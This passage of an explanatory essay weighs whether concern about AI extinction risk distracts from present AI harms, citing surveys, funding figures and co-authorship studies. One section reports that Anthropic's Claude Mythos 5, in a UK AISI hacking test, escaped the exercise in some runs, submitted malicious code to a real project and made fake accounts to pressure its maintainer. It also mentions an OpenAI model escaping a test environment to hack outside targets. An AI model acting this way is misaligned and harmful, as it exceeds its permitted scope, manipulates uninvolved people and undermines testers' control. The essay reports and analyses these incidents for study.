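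Grunewald also found that Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organizations had mostly held steady or grown. Using a statistical model, Grunewald estimated that interest in existential risk slightly increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an AI ethics group, and slightly reduced searches for copyright and "AI ethics". For most topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate, since it probably left out other causes. On Twitter, AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before, and Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around the time of the warnings or soon after.

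Grants for work on present harms continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years; its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's current harms. Häggström thinks Grunewald's figures point quite clearly to a net gain for AI ethics that year, but warns they cannot establish the cause. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular, and AI ethics might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings.

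Grunewald considered environmentalism as a parallel, since concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. The comparison was largely inconclusive, because air pollution has fallen in richer countries but might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", is useful to cite here because he remains skeptical about extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which he also co-wrote, responded to the one-sentence statement. It asked whether extinction by AI was as pressing as the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, and argued that industry leaders who believed it was should shut down their data centers immediately.

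When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the worry about individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from the worry about coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had not borne out the second either. Since the executive order, he had seen many cases of the safety and ethics coalitions benefiting from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgment, but he had no obvious reason to favor the safety side.

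More recent funding figures also show no collapse in support for work on present harms. According to Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative, in October 2025. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists recipients such as TechEquity, which received $500,000 to hold the technology industry accountable for its effects on the economy. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organizations in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Eighteen funders have since pledged €10 million, the fund announced in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

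On the other side, the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the AI fund of the largest safety donor made 184 grants in 2025 and has made 46 so far in 2026. These counts leave out the size of the grants, so they don't allow a fair comparison. But the money comes from a different source, mainly the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If they had never heard of extinction by AI, they might have spent it on something unrelated to AI, and groups that fight algorithmic discrimination might have no more money than they do now. Researchers' time and politicians' attention are probably easier to divert than donations.

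### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

Hardly anyone has tested whether attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. Häggström found that calls for the other community to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each community to accuse the other of taking its attention. People in AI safety rarely minded the ethicists' work, and were more often annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction. Mowshowitz does complain that concern with present harms has hurt efforts to address extinction risk, but mainly because of what quarrels over AI ethics did to the word "safety".

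One reader of Mowshowitz's comments on the study thought the reverse effect, in which worry about present harms distracts from extinction, could be more serious. Stopping companies from building a dangerous superintelligence would also stop them from building a racist one. But someone who worries only about racism might be satisfied with a superintelligence that was fair but equally dangerous, and might draw money and talented people into building it.

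Hoes and Gilardi already have data that could help, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms but also rated existential risks. The article plots those ratings but doesn't estimate how the headlines changed them. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate that effect. Newer surveys often ask only about immediate harms or only about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed an audience at Harvard about existential risk before and after a book talk.

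*Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes how policymakers at the 2025 AI summit in Paris moved away from existential risk. It supports this shift for now because resources are limited. Concern about bias or fraud may not have caused the shift, however, since governments were also competing for AI investment.

Some campaigners hope that concern about present harms will lead people to care about the larger risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday concerns such as jobs and children, and expect the resulting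 public pressure to produce rules that reduce catastrophic risks too. Their test did not measure whether public pressure would produce such rules, or whether hearing about jobs made people care more or less about extinction.

The research firm Engagious tried something closer to this in the summer of 2026, in focus groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that began with current problems such as jobs and privacy before turning to catastrophe. The first-round scripts cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not convince conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic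 risk much more plausible. The firm had no control group and changed other parts of the script as well, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

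## Which harms does the line sort badly?

The OpenAI model's escape and hacking, which Engagious described to its focus groups, are hard to place on either side of the line. The damage was limited, so the harm was mundane, but people who worry about extinction fear that kind of escape.

Cases like this are hard to classify because the line combines several contrasts. People usually picture mundane harms as small, present, observed, repairable and caused by people, and existential harms as vast, future, predicted, final and caused by an AI's own aims. If a harm falls on the same side of all five contrasts, it doesn't matter which one someone has in mind. Of the four cases below, only the biased hiring tool does so.

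| | Size | Timing | Evidence | Cause | Can people repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Small for society, serious for each applicant | Present | Observed | People, who choose the data and the tool | Usually |
| AI-assisted pathogen | Vast | Future | Predicted | A person who misuses AI | Survivors could recover, but extinction would be final |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Vast, in small steps | Future, or just beginning | Mostly predicted | Many people's choices, and perhaps the aims of AI systems | At first, but perhaps not later |
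| UK test of July 2026 | Small | Past | Observed | An AI's own choice of methods | Yes |

An AI-made pathogen could cause vast harm, but a human would be responsible for it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Kasirzadeh groups such pathogens with discrimination and misinformation as social risks, the kind that AI ethics usually studies. She also notes that writers normally separate social from existential risks by how far the harm spreads and whether civilization can recover. By that standard, the worst pathogens are existential risks.

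### A small harm with a worrying cause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered the last case in the table on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had been testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with a common security exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking.

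According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

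It may be too strong to say that the model had aims of its own, since people had told it to get the flag and it apparently attacked outsiders as a way of getting it. But in some of the best-known stories about extinction, the AI also does harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In one that Kasirzadeh retells, people ask an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs. The story rests on the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to avoid being switched off.

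One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the people were not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by running the model in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies gave similar results.

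The test conditions were unusually permissive, so the 9 runs in 43 are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would see such behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also described the situation as a test more often, which makes it hard to know how they would act if they did not treat it as one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

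It seems more sensible to treat the July test like an aviation near miss, which investigators study because the next one could be a crash, than to sort it by its damage and put it with the week's minor hacking stories. The damage depended partly on what Mythos 5 could do, and later models will be able to do more. Still, part of the remedy was ordinary computer security. The institute has improved its monitoring and its sandboxing, which isolates a system during a test, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default.

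### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

Timing is probably the least useful of the five contrasts, but it gave the two sides their most common names. The names made more sense a few years ago. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021, AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future was usually estimated to be decades away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, the most respected of the time, gave a median of about 30 years. After the rapid progress of generative AI, many estimates fell below ten years. Häggström argued in 2024 that it was confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts thought it might happen that decade, and he proposed giving up the terms.

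Not everyone accepts such short timelines. A person who thinks AI is 40 years from threatening human control can still reasonably call the threat long-term. But two people can agree about what an AI takeover would be and disagree about when it might come, so naming the threat by its date means adopting one side's forecast. The term "long-term" also suggests that the problem can wait, which would be a mistake even on a long forecast if the preparations take decades too.

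"Near-term" is no better as a name for mundane harms, because bias and fraud will not end soon. The July test, which provides some evidence about loss of control, has also already happened.

### How small harms could add up

People usually picture an existential catastrophe as a single terrible event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment at which humanity failed. She calls this kind of danger from AI "decisive" and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse it cannot recover from. Climate change is similar, because each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

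Kasirzadeh's four-stage account of how this could happen comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. The chain below illustrates the stages with harms from Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which is set in 2040.

1. A disturbance begins. AI-made forgeries become so common that people struggle to tell genuine recordings and documents from fakes.
2. The disturbance spreads. People lose confidence in news and official records, and then in messages that seem to come from their friends.
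3. The effects reinforce each other. Governments respond to the disorder with more AI surveillance, citizens resist, and governments watch them more closely. Each round weakens democratic institutions, which are also coping with the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
4. Society crosses a threshold. A modest shock, perhaps a cyberattack on the power grid that a healthier country would have survived, sets off one failure after another, and there is no recovery.

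Society may partly recover from some of the blows along the way, so a good year would not prove that the danger had passed.

Kasirzadeh's argument has the least support at the fourth stage, where it needs the most. Societies have recovered from wars and depressions, and Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment without estimating how likely the collapse is or where the threshold lies. Some of the harms in the scenario are also large. Besides lost jobs, it includes private laboratories using AI to make deadlier pathogens, which could be catastrophic on their own.

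Even so, the argument shows a weakness in the idea of a mundane harm, because some harms damage society's ability to notice and repair the others. If forgeries make all evidence doubtful, courts become worse at handling every kind of case, including those about biased hiring tools. Kasirzadeh does not think every social risk could end in catastrophe, and it would be reasonable to worry most about those that weaken courts, elections and the press.

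If Kasirzadeh is right, Geoffrey Hinton drew too sharp a contrast in 2023, when he told CNN that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's because hers were not "existentially serious". The discrimination Gebru worries about might still be less dangerous than the harms Hinton worries about, but nobody could know this just from the size of each harm.

Mowshowitz has a good reply. His line already allows for slow disasters, because it doesn't depend on how quickly humanity loses control. He counts gradual disempowerment as an existential risk, meaning that people hand over influence to AI systems bit by bit until they can't take it back. On this view, Kasirzadeh has described another route to an outcome that was already on the existential side.

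The reply works for the outcome but less well for the steps that lead to it. A weekly newsletter would put a forgery with the deepfakes and a round of layoffs under "They Took Our Jobs". No single week's news would show that these had become an existential matter. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to spot than Kasirzadeh's collapse, because it may involve no visible harm. If a company let AI set its prices, then choose its staff and finally decide its strategy, and profits rose each time, each step would look like mundane utility.

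### How separate are the two fields?

A harm that falls between AI ethics and AI safety may get less attention if researchers in the two fields rarely work together. Two studies have measured how often they do.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these contained keywords from both fields. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had worked together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

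Roytburg and Miller also found that connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network write papers with a great many others. A clearer sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from different fields could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

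The two camps also overlap. Of the researchers in the network, 51% had published work with keywords from both fields, though keywords are a crude test. People can also read and use each other's papers without writing one together.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what the papers themselves contain. Of their 3,555 papers, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so they took the other 1,780 from an existing collection and the work of 35 safety laboratories and researchers. They rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and integration measured how far it combined the concerns of both. Counting 3 or 4 as high and 1 or 2 as low on each scale gives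 four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Coexistence means the fields' concerns appear side by side but nobody discusses where they conflict, as when a team agrees to have some members handle fairness and others alignment. Critical bridging means working together while being open about disagreements. Confrontation means rejecting the other field's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear loss of control assume abilities that real AI systems often lack.

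Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Researchers writing about noisy data in image recognition have no particular reason to mention social justice. The figure shows how seldom researchers discuss the other field in print, but it is weak evidence of whether they dislike it.

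An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers after reading their full text, except for 19 that it did not read in full and that the table leaves out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every one that the model had first placed in a rare mode. Their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if an explanation convinced them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they look, because its explanations influenced the scores it was compared with. The exact counts in the rare modes are therefore uncertain, although an error of a few dozen papers would barely change the 95.4%.

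Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. But this compares 26 papers with 6, and the great majority of ethics papers were not confrontational.

### Should they join?

Roytburg and Miller want to combine control and justice in "a unified, resilient, and truly effective discipline". They recommend joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields, and tests that a model could pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated groups fairly. They also want the fields to share methods. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' methods of consulting the public could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should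 follow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work together on shared problems, but leave open whether the communities or their philosophies can or should come together. One such problem is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. For example, researchers have found that some methods for reducing toxic language in a model also bias it against marginalized groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying systematically how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict.

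Both fields also face the problem of what a test of an AI system can establish. Among papers that engaged with or drew on the other field, about three quarters from each field raised this concern. Ethics researchers complain that many tests don't define what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". The July test raises a similar difficulty because testers can't easily tell how much a model's behavior depends on its belief that nothing is real. A better theory of testing would help researchers evaluate both hiring tools and Mythos 5.

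Only six papers that crossed between the fields dealt with what happens when many AI systems interact, even though systems that are each safe alone might still fail as a group. Some accumulative harms could also arise this way.

Merging the fields entirely is riskier. Separate groups can pursue different lines of research, and if one group's assumptions are wrong, the other may not share the mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see some value in confrontation and disengagement. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and who gets to decide what is "real" safety work. Disengagement lets researchers work on technical problems and may protect their funding from political quarrels. A joint test might also encourage the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger warned about. A chatbot could resist every known trick and treat all groups of people equally without anyone learning whether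 a much more capable system would try to escape control.

Some disagreements would also remain if the two fields merged. Safety researchers often worry that criminals will misuse models that anyone can download, while some ethics researchers worry that a few companies will control AI if such models aren't available. Better evidence about misuse would narrow the dispute, but people would still differ over how much danger to accept to keep power spread out. A single field that had to publish one recommendation might hide that difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would rather researchers state plainly which of their disputes are about facts and which are about values.
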